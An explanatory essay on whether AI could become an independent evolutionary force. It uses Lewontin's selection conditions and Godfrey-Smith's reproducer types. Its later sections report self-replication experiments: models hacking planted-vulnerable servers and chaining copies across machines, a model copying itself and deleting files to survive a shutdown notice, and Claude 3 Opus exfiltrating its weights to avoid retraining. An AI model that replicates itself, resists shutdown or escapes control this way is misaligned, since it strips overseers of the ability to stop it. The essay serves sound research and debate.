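# Whether AI would need to reproduce, mutate and be selected to become an independent evolutionary force, and what people now supply in their place

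## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Since Darwin published the theory in 1859, people have wondered whether it could also apply to machines. The question became more practical as artificial intelligence advanced. In May 2023 a group of prominent researchers signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who fear that outcome argue from evolution that AI systems will compete, those that look after themselves will spread, and people will lose control of them. Critics answer that this is poor biology, because AI systems do not reproduce, mutate or face natural selection, and that they would soon stop working if people no longer built their chips, powered them and repaired them.

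The dispute continues. In *Biology don't care* (2026), a post on the blog Pharyngula, the biologist PZ Myers complained that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use words such as "reproduce" and "independent" in different senses.

### Origin of the debate

According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, the American botanist Asa Gray was perhaps the first to publish an analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. In July 1860 Gray compared Darwin's theory to boatbuilding. Builders alter a rudder or a rig, sailors keep the better boats, and the old types go out of use. Gray recognized that the comparison failed in one respect, because boats do not have offspring.

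Three years later Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, took the comparison further in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals. Clocks, for example, had shrunk into watches because people wanted watches. Machines were constantly gaining "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler expected them to become the superior race.

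Butler also listed what machines would still need from people: feeding, repair, burial, and help in "the parturition of their young". He thought that without people they would fare as badly as people would without animals, or worse. He inferred from this dependence that machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, yet the letter ends by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. Today's critics find the same dependence reassuring. Butler accepted that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, because people had an interest in giving them some. Commentators disagree about how far he meant to support or criticise Darwin.

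Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, told a Cambridge discussion club about an imaginary machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental differences. The ones that found fuel most easily would run longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation". Marshall's machines would evolve without people, unlike Butler's machines of 1863, which evolve because people choose among them and build them.

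### The argument from dependence

Blair Fix, a scientist who publishes research on the blog Economics from the Top Down, framed the modern argument in 2023 by asking what the AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on farms and lorries, and then on digestion, which works whether or not the person understands it. Fix calls such abilities "competence without comprehension", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A virus takes over its host's copying machinery, and a bird flies, without understanding how. Survival and reproduction depend on these abilities, but Fix thinks machines imitate only the conscious layer on top, such as chess, arithmetic and conversation.

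In numbered steps the argument runs:

1. A mind needs a body and lasts only as long as the body does.
2. The body of an AI is a server farm, which people design, power and repair. It neither maintains itself nor copies itself.
3. Nobody knows how to build a machine that does both, and there is no evidence that anything except evolution over aeons can produce one.
4. Something without such a body cannot end humanity, because people can pull its plug.
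5. The existential risk from AI (the risk to humanity's survival) is therefore "precisely zero".

Step 2 is a factual claim and was plainly right about the AI of 2023. Step 3 is shakier. Fix concedes that machines might learn to sustain and copy themselves ("Maybe they could"), but bets that they would have to evolve to do it, starting from something like an artificial cell and taking a billion years. The history of life shows that blind trial and error can produce a self-maintaining body and that this took a very long time, but not that engineers, who can plan a design and copy a finished one, must do it the same way. One of Fix's examples is also out of date. He described driving as a humble skill that people struggled to get machines to acquire, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

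The conclusion depends on step 4, which Fix covers in about a sentence. Whether people could shut an AI down depends on whether they noticed the trouble in time and agreed to act, and on how many computers it was running on. A model with copies on thousands of computers under different owners would have to be shut down on every one. These are questions about control, and the theory of evolution does not settle them.

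### The argument from past extinctions

A more cautious case comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay of 2023 in the magazine Noema. The four are AI researchers, three of them at universities in Montreal and one at Google. Their target is the idea that a more intelligent species "naturally" wipes out a less intelligent one. They point to the Late Devonian, when plants diversified, changed the atmosphere and so helped to bring about a mass extinction. Three quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably brighter than a plant. From there they reason roughly as follows:

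1. When one species has ended another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or its ecological niche.
2. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people give it its energy, materials, chips and networks.
3. AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill very many if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would have the chance to stop governments from building such systems.
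4. AI's carbon emissions are tiny beside those of construction and transport, and people decide how far its infrastructure grows.
5. A superintelligent AI (one better than people at almost any mental task) would presumably see that it depended on people and try to preserve them. Mutualism, a relation from which both species gain, is therefore likelier than competition.
6. So AI acting on its own cannot cause human extinction in any of the ways in which extinctions have happened before.

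They also named the condition that would change their minds. If mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and all their supply chains ran without people, then "perhaps" a superintelligence could decide that humans were superfluous. They thought such automation was a remote prospect because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and they expected people to have a chance to intervene at every large step towards it.

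An opponent can accept that step 2 is true now but argue that it may not remain so. Governments and companies have reasons to give AI systems more authority over infrastructure, since those that do may gain an economic or military advantage over those that hold back. On this view, people could stop at each checkpoint, but competition gives them a reason to continue. If full automation takes a hundred and fifty years rather than fifteen, the problem arises later but is largely the same.

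Step 5 has a different kind of gap. An AI has a reason to keep the people whose work it needs for as long as it needs them, but that dependence gives it no reason to leave them in charge. People depend on cattle and still control them. Butler made this point about horses and dogs, and it holds even if AI always depends on people.

The Devonian example, too, both supports the argument and counts against it. Intelligence has had little to do with which species drove others extinct over hundreds of millions of years, but in the last hundred thousand years humans, with a very large lead in intelligence, have wiped out many species, often without wishing to, because they wanted the land. The Devonian plants changed the air merely by growing, without hunting or intending anything. If extinction can come about this way, the argument depends mostly on step 4, which rests on AI's emissions around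 2023 and on people's continued control over its growth.

### Whether AI evolves and whether it is dangerous

Readers of these essays often conflate the conclusion that AI is not an evolutionary force with the conclusion that it is not dangerous, or at least cannot endanger humanity as a whole, although neither follows from the other.

A nuclear weapon does not eat, repair itself or reproduce. Fix groups it with hammers and chatbots as a tool whose risk lies in what people choose to do with it, and readily calls AI dangerous in that sense. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions, and they write that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". To conclude that there is "zero risk" because AI does not sustain or copy itself, Fix also needs separate evidence that nothing of this kind could do irreparable harm before people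 stopped it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI could evolve by some form of selection without becoming selfish or dangerous. In Boudry's view, whether it becomes so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Breeders, for example, can produce docile animals by choosing which ones reproduce.

Boudry notes that most arguments for AI risk do not mention evolution. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself whatever its goal, because it can achieve almost nothing once someone has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This argument does not depend on how the system came about, so proof that AI does not evolve would not affect it. Such proof would seriously weaken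 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives towards self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks on this ground in *The Selfish Machine*.

Fix's breakfast question applies to designed AI as well as evolved AI. Either kind would lose its electricity if it killed the people who run the power stations and had nothing to replace them. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer uses "a little math", not evolution, to question whether AI could kill everybody.

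### What natural selection requires

Biologists have a short list of requirements, and most versions of it go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness passes from parent to offspring. (Fitness here means the rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment.) The last item was not quite right, as the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed with a simple case. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height has by then stopped making any difference to the number of offspring. Height has to be heritable, and fitness need not be. Lewontin's later wording avoids the trouble:

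- Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin as calling these conditions "necessary as well as sufficient".

A small example shows how they work together. Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria in more broth than they could use up, one of which divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith supplies numbers for such a case. A cell of type A splits in two after one day and a cell of type B after two days, and the daughters are always of the parent's type. Once each strain contains cells of mixed ages, it grows by a fixed factor λ per day, and λ is the solution of

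1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance that a cell reaches age x and m(x) is the number of offspring it has at that age. Type A has two offspring at age one, so 1 = 2/λ and λ is 2. Type B has two offspring at age two, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ is √2, or about 1.41.

These growth factors can serve as the fitnesses, w. If p is the share of A in the population today, its share tomorrow is

p' = p × w / w̄

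where w is the fitness of A and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Start with 10 cells of A and 90 of B. The average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.41, which comes to about 1.47, and A's share rises from 10% to 0.1 × 2 / 1.47, or 13.6%. After ten days it is 78%, and after twenty it is 99%. Nothing starved or fought along the way. By the tenth day the B cells have multiplied from 90 to 2,880, but there are 10,240 of A.

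The change stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If every cell is of type A, w equals w̄ and p stays at 1. If the two types divide equally fast, w again equals w̄ and p stays where it began. If daughters did not take after their parents, so that every new cell had a one in ten chance of being an A whatever its parent's type, the share of A among new cells would stay at one in ten however fast A divided.

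The conditions leave out several things that people associate with evolution. Lewontin did not require a shortage of anything, and he did not require genes, since a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. Selection can still take place if somebody steers the variation, though it may explain less of the outcome. He also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology.

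Natural selection also doesn't require things to copy themselves. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Mistakes in copying produced variants. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The RNA evolved even though it had no metabolism and relied on the experimenters for everything. Its copying is a case of what Godfrey-Smith elsewhere calls scaffolded reproduction, which depends on machinery outside the thing copied. Something that depends on people can therefore still evolve by natural selection, though its dependence may affect whether it counts as independent.

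These conditions are so undemanding that it is easy to find natural selection at work in AI. *Darwin's LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the three questions to today's large language models (LLMs) and presents selection as a force that already shapes them. That may well be correct, but car models and cookery books would probably pass the same test. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat natural selection as a matter of degree. The more that intelligent agents plan and direct the process, the less it resembles the standard Darwinian case, even where it satisfies the minimal definition.

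### What an AI system consists of

Applying the conditions to AI first requires deciding what counts as an individual and its offspring. This is obvious for bacteria but less so for an AI system, whose parts come into being in quite different ways.

| Part | What it is | How another one comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds | A computer copies the file, normally without a single error |
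| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions | A computer copies it like any other program; programmers and AI models often rewrite it |
| Running process | The weights and harness loaded into memory and at work | A person or a program starts it, and it ends when the machine stops |
| Chips | The processors and memory on which the process runs | A factory makes each one from raw materials and a design |
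| Power | The electricity that the chips and their cooling use | Power stations must generate it continuously; it leaves no copy |

A bacterium that divides gives its daughters the genetic text, the machinery that reads it, and the cell wall around both, but not food. A computer that copies an AI's weights produces only the equivalent of the genetic text. The copy can run only where somebody has already installed suitable chips and connected them to power. AI researchers use "self-replication" to mean that an AI system puts a working copy of its weights and harness on another computer that already exists, without human help during the process.

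This explains how one person can correctly say that AI copies itself in minutes and another that AI cannot reproduce, since they have different parts in mind. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, argues that an advanced AI could not escape evolution, because any code it introduced would remain subject to selection along with all other physically stored code. If the individual is the stored code, then chips and power are part of its environment, as the enzyme was part of the RNA's environment. Fix takes the individual to be the whole body, including the server farm, and by that definition no AI reproduces unless a factory builds another server farm. Lewontin's conditions do not decide between the two definitions, because he applied them to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations.

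### Three meanings of "independent evolutionary force"

The phrase itself is ambiguous, and the arguments for and against it change with its meaning.

In the weakest sense, AI is an evolutionary force if it changes how something else evolves, especially human beings. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) describes AI systems that persist without leaving descendants. Their makers retrain them, improvements carry over into the next version, and the systems alter the conditions in which people live, choose and have children. Tools and language also altered those conditions. Butler took this view in a second letter to the newspaper, in 1865, where he called his readers "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". For AI to be a force of this kind, people must vary, inherit and differ in fitness, but the AI need not.

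Rainey also considers a closer union, in which institutions ensure that every child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. Human and AI would then reproduce as a pair, and selection could act on the pair as a unit. He warns that the human might then become essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion, a once free-living bacterium that now supplies energy inside other cells. The AI would hardly be evolving independently, but it would be more than a tool.

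In a stronger sense, AI itself evolves, but under human control. People decide which models to train further, which to sell and which to delete. According to Quillette, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this a breeder scenario. Boudry and Friederich speak of domesticated AI. Such systems can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, as do dogs and wheat, which breeding has changed enormously. This is a real evolutionary force, but breeders choose its direction, so far as they understand what they are choosing.

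An independent evolutionary force, in the strongest sense, is AI that evolves and keeps itself going without people. This requires both that no person controls which systems get copied and that no person supplies what the copies need. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment beyond human control, involves only the first condition. So does "feral" AI, Boudry and Friederich's term for AI that reproduces on its own without human supervision.

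Some biological lineages have escaped control without becoming self-sufficient. Rainey discusses transmissible cancers, including a venereal tumour of dogs and a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils. Each began as the cells of a single animal, escaped the body's regulation, and now spreads between animals, accumulating mutations and undergoing natural selection over many generations. The animals do not control the copying, but the tumours depend on them entirely. An AI that spread across rented or stolen computers would be much like these tumours. People would no longer choose which versions multiplied, but human industry would still supply all the chips and electricity. Marshall's imaginary machine, which finds its own fuel and builds its own offspring, would be independent in both respects. Fix's breakfast question highlights the absence of such a machine.

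## Reproduction: copying oneself and being copied

Fix is right that no server farm makes another server farm. But since 2025, several research groups have reported AI systems that install working copies of themselves on other computers. Both can be true because reproducers differ in how much of the copying they do themselves. Viruses raise the same difficulty in biology, and Godfrey-Smith has developed terms for it.

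### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from a loose definition of reproduction as the production of a new individual that is caused mainly by particular earlier individuals, its parents, and is broadly of the same kind as them. This separates reproduction from growth, which adds no new individual, and from the appearance of things that have no definite parents. It also excludes the making of artefacts such as chips, which are not the same kind of thing as their makers.

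In a later chapter, *Individuals* (2018), Godfrey-Smith restates the book's division of reproducers into three kinds:

- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has the machinery of reproduction inside it. It depends on outside conditions but does its own copying.
- A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce, in this case cells.
- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends on machinery outside itself. Once a virus has got into a cell, the cell copies the viral genes and builds the coats of the new viruses.

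Collectives are harder to judge, because any group of living things grows when its members breed, whether or not the group itself reproduces. Godfrey-Smith asks whether each new collective starts from a narrow stage such as a single cell, whether only some of the parts can found a new whole, and how closely the parts work together. An animal scores highly on all three, but a herd of buffalo that splits in two scores poorly, and it is doubtful whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. The three kinds of reproducer also have no sharp boundaries between them. A human cell is mostly a simple reproducer, but its mitochondria multiply partly on their own schedule.

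A bacterium differs from a virus in having its own machinery for reproduction. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* (Stencel 2016) describes a simple reproducer as one that has its own machinery and needs only resources from outside. This distinction helps to sort what people supply to AI. Electricity is a resource, like a bacterium's food, so needing it does not distinguish AI from any living thing. A processor is machinery, because it carries out the copying and everything else the AI does. An AI system that runs on chips it cannot make is therefore a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. Marshall's imaginary machine, which built its own offspring, would have been a simple reproducer.

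### The comparison with viruses

Viruses evolve without containing their own means of copying, though critics who point to AI's dependence often assume that nothing can. A retrovirus, such as HIV, carries its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, the cell acquires a DNA version of those genes. The cell later copies this DNA back into RNA and makes the proteins for the new virus's coat. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. Small variations still pass reliably from one virus to the next, and retroviruses evolve.

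Some philosophers define reproduction more strictly. James Griesemer requires that parents pass on some of their own material and that offspring develop before they can reproduce in turn. A copied file could never be offspring by that standard, because a computer writes it afresh on another disk. Godfrey-Smith accepts that passing on material is important in most reproduction, but he doesn't require it, because that would exclude retroviruses, which are among the clearest examples of things that evolve. He seems right if the definition is meant to identify what natural selection can act on.

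A weaker version of the critics' premise still holds. Godfrey-Smith grants that reproduction of this sort depends on other things that reproduce differently. Viruses, for example, could not exist without cells. Likewise, AI systems could not copy themselves unless something else kept making computers, which limits how independent they can be.

The degree to which an AI system is scaffolded can also vary. When an engineer copies a file of weights, the file is as passive as a gene that a cell copies. But an AI agent (a model whose harness lets it take actions on a computer) can find out what the copy needs, move the files, notice that the installation has failed and try something else. No virus does anything comparable, because a virus particle can do nothing without a cell's metabolism. Experiments over the past two years have measured how much of this work an agent can take over from people.

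### Copying to a computer that researchers provide

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model a simple harness that let it type commands into a computer, then told the model to replicate itself on a second machine. Both machines were containers, compartments of a single server that behave like separate computers.

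The instruction included a passkey and the address of a login service that would start the second machine, but not the steps to follow. The researchers also left some necessary programs off the installation list so that the system would have to identify them. A trial succeeded if the model and harness were running on the second machine before time ran out and replied to a greeting. The limit was two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and 40 minutes for the rest.

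Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that did better on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69. The rates for individual models are rough because each had only ten trials. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

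Pan and colleagues' definition requires the copy to be separate, so that it keeps working if the original stops. They therefore excluded models such as OpenAI's, which outsiders can reach only over the internet. A copy of the harness would still send all its requests to OpenAI's server, so both the original and the copy would stop if the company switched the server off. There is a similar question about whether strawberry plants are separate while a runner still joins them.

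The team also tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, in more complicated scenarios. In one, the model received a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old system. The researchers asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites the paper as evidence that AI has replicated "without explicit prompting". This is correct in that nobody told the model to copy itself. But the notice gave the old system's risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, and asking a system to stay in operation through a shutdown comes close to asking for a copy. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model would copy itself for reasons of its own. In another test, the second machine had too little disk space, and the model deleted files there to make room.

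### Testing the skills separately

Pan and colleagues gave their models several things that a runaway AI would have to get for itself. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to cover these as well. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running without people regaining control. Its 20 families of tasks include opening an account with a cloud company and making a copy that can itself make copies. The tests took place in a closed environment, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible.

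AISI tested seven models. None could do all the tasks, but in 15 of the 20 task families the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of 20. The measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But it is appropriate here, since an agent that nobody is watching can usually try again.

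The models were good at buying computing power through ordinary websites, but all of them failed the identity check, which requires a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity card. They also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded from the design of its tests that a model lacking one of the necessary skills probably cannot replicate in the wild, but that a model with each of them separately might still fail to combine them.

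### The whole process

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities of AI. The researchers told models to break into a second computer, install a model and harness on it, and check that the new copy answered. No person helped during a run. The target had one deliberately planted weakness and no other defences.

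Some models often refused the task, so the researchers calculated success rates from the remaining runs. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Weights it installed | All runs | Runs it did not refuse | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
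| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it changes the comparison. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% when refusals are excluded, but across all runs Qwen succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 15%. Refusals are a weak safeguard in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

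Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but produced only two working copies. Most of its failures came while it was moving the weights, a file of about 119 gigabytes, to the other machine. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, moved them in almost every run. The targets were easy, so the break-in rates would surely be lower against a well-defended company, but the installation rates depend less on how easy the targets were.

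The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It installed itself on the second machine and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same on the third machine, and the copy there did the same on the fourth. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they began each hop from a saved copy of an earlier success. The success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed between hops, so the falling rate does not necessarily mean that the copies had become worse.

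A chain of this sort grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody switches it off. At a success rate of 33%, that takes slightly more than three attempts, and at 6% it takes about seventeen. A replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that ran unnoticed for a day could make enough attempts at either rate, provided it kept finding suitable machines as weak as the ones in the test.

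That is a large proviso. People had supplied a good deal in all three sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Instructions | Access to the other computer | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A command to replicate | A passkey and the address of a service that started the machine | One server with eight AI processors, the harness and the weights |
| AISI | A goal for each task | Different for each task, often through simulated accounts | A closed test environment with mock services |
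| Air and colleagues | A prompt to break in and install a copy | The target's name and a planted weakness | Servers with suitable processors, some of them rented, plus the harness and the weights |

People also paid for the electricity each time. In such papers, "no human intervention" means that nobody intervened between the command and the result, not that the AI managed without people. That period is reasonable to measure, just as a virologist would time an infection in a dish of cells that somebody had grown for the purpose.

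### When one model installs another

The highest figure in Palisade's results, Claude's 81%, is the hardest to interpret. Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers simulated replication by having them install Qwen, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Because Claude installed a different model, it is unclear whether this counts as Claude reproducing.

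One way to identify the parent is to ask where the new system's traits come from. A human engineer who did Claude's job equally well would have produced the same Qwen, while a file containing another model would have produced that model instead. The traits therefore come from the file, and the parent is Qwen. Claude's role resembles that of the growers who have propagated the Red Delicious apple from a single tree in Iowa. A more skilful grower leaves more trees but does not pass on any traits to them.

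*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, includes an exchange on a very similar case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a couple who have a laboratory read their genomes. A program shuffles the two genomes together as sperm and egg would, and the laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into a human egg. Dennett thought the baby was clearly the couple's child, and Godfrey-Smith agreed, although they differed over whether this made heredity a transfer of information. When biologists announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome a few days later, Godfrey-Smith remarked that it had "a formal parent and a material parent". When Claude installs a copy of Qwen, the Qwen file is likewise the copy's formal parent, and Claude does the laboratory's job.

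A new generation need not look like the old one. A fern's spores grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, which biologists count as part of the fern's reproduction, and those plants go on to produce ferns. Nothing in Palisade's experiments suggests that Qwen would likewise go on to produce Claude.

A better objection is that instructions can reproduce even when the model changes. In the chain across four countries, each copy passed on the original prompt. If a Claude agent passed its prompt to Qwen, and Qwen passed it to a third model, the prompts would form a lineage. Air and colleagues mention model substitution as one way a runaway system might get around the difficulty of moving its own weights. This would be real reproduction, but of a piece of text, with the models serving as the means of copying it. Whether it mattered would depend on the instructions in the text.

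In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, models downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying the weights on their own machine. The result is the same if the two files are identical. But if the parent had changed since its release, only a copy from its own disk would inherit the change. An AI that always reinstalled itself from a public website would therefore multiply without passing on anything it had acquired.

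So the 81% measures what Claude can do with weights it can already access. Air and colleagues present these runs as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they match today's best models. To reproduce itself, Claude would have to get its own weights off Anthropic's servers and then find hardware large enough to run them.

### Replication outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented an AI model spreading its own weights from computer to computer outside a laboratory. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an article on the Palisade experiment, quotes an expert named O'Reilly, who pointed out that malicious software has copied itself for decades but knew of nobody who had done this in the wild with a locally run language model.

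In June, Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, described a prototype that learns as it spreads, which its makers hope will help people prepare for such malware. In October, Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread without data centres. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. It also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters had trouble finishing. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below that size, succeeded in a third of Palisade's runs, but it had a data-centre processor to run on.

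In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that small models might be only months away from spreading across devices such as smart televisions and ovens. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), an article by the security company Red Code, reports that the research equipment included cheap Android TV boxes, but that the research does not show a fully autonomous worm in the wild. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) thought the threat less novel than it seems.

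The lack of known cases is some evidence that replication in the wild is still difficult or that few people have tried it. It is weaker evidence that no copy is running anywhere, because the large file transfers and busy AI processors involved are normal in the industry. A large and growing population of copies would be harder to miss.

In all these experiments, researchers told the models what to do, so the results don't show whether models would try to copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues cite AISI figures in which success on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. They also cite a test in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the comparison group, the figure was 0.5%.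 Models may therefore try to copy themselves under particular pressures, but there is little sign so far that they are inclined to do so otherwise. An evolving population could start without that inclination, because a person who wanted an AI worm could instruct the first copy to replicate, as Palisade did, and later copies would inherit the instructions.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

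Governments and AI companies have treated autonomous replication as a warning sign mainly because it could stop people from shutting an AI down, despite Fix's assurance that they can. Ministers at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval among the capabilities that could bring severe risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to Air and colleagues, the policy originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model capable of autonomous replication. Version 2.0, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

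OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also given self-replication less weight. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier version that counted self-replication with minimal human instruction among the critical risks. According to Air and colleagues, version 2 moved replication from the "tracked" capabilities to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

The companies made these changes while the measured ability was rising quickly, so they appear to have relaxed a limit as their models approached it. A more charitable reading is that this ability alone may be a poor reason to block a release, because a model that can install software on a badly defended server may not be able to survive afterwards. OpenAI also kept replication as a research subject, and Anthropic ran its own replication tests in 2026. But a test result that only prompts further study constrains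 a company less than one that blocks a release.

### More copies and more chips

Müller and colleagues write that the replication seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it allows a transition to their ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls which systems multiply. If they are right, it matters a great deal where the copies could run. Every copy in these experiments went to a computer that already existed, and the same would be true in that scenario.

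If each copy tried to copy itself once an hour, succeeded a third of the time and was never switched off, the population would grow by a third every hour. It would double in about two and a half hours, and one copy would become a million in two days. In practice, the copies would run out of suitable machines long before that. Air and colleagues' method works only on computers with enough video memory for the model, which are still a small fraction of the servers on the internet. They expect finding vulnerable ones to be the main bottleneck. Smaller models or a boom in data centres would increase the number of suitable computers. Copying by itself adds no computers, so once the suitable ones are full, a new copy needs space that another program is using.

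Viruses also run out of cells, but cells divide, so an infected animal that recovers replaces the ones it lost. Factories have to make every new processor. An AI system could copy itself for years, varying and evolving, and still be a scaffolded reproducer that depends on processors that wear out. To reproduce as a bacterium does, it would also have to make the processors.

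## Whether one long-lived system could evolve without offspring

An AI system able to make its own processors could replace each part as it wore out and run for centuries without offspring. Under Lewontin's conditions, a lone system cannot evolve, because there is no population for selection to change. Some philosophers of biology think these conditions are too narrow and that natural selection can work without reproduction. The AI safety writer Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that the parts of a single machine would form an evolving population, even if the machine as a whole never reproduced.

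### Persistence instead of offspring

The quaking aspen can spread by seed, but it also sends out underground runners that sprout into what look like new trees. These share one root system, so a whole grove may be a single plant. The largest grove covers more than 100 acres, and groves can survive for thousands of years. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, Bouchard (2008) drew on clonal plants, colonies and ecosystems to argue that biologists can measure fitness by how well a lineage persists. On this view, an aspen that spreads and survives is an evolutionary success even if it leaves few seedlings.

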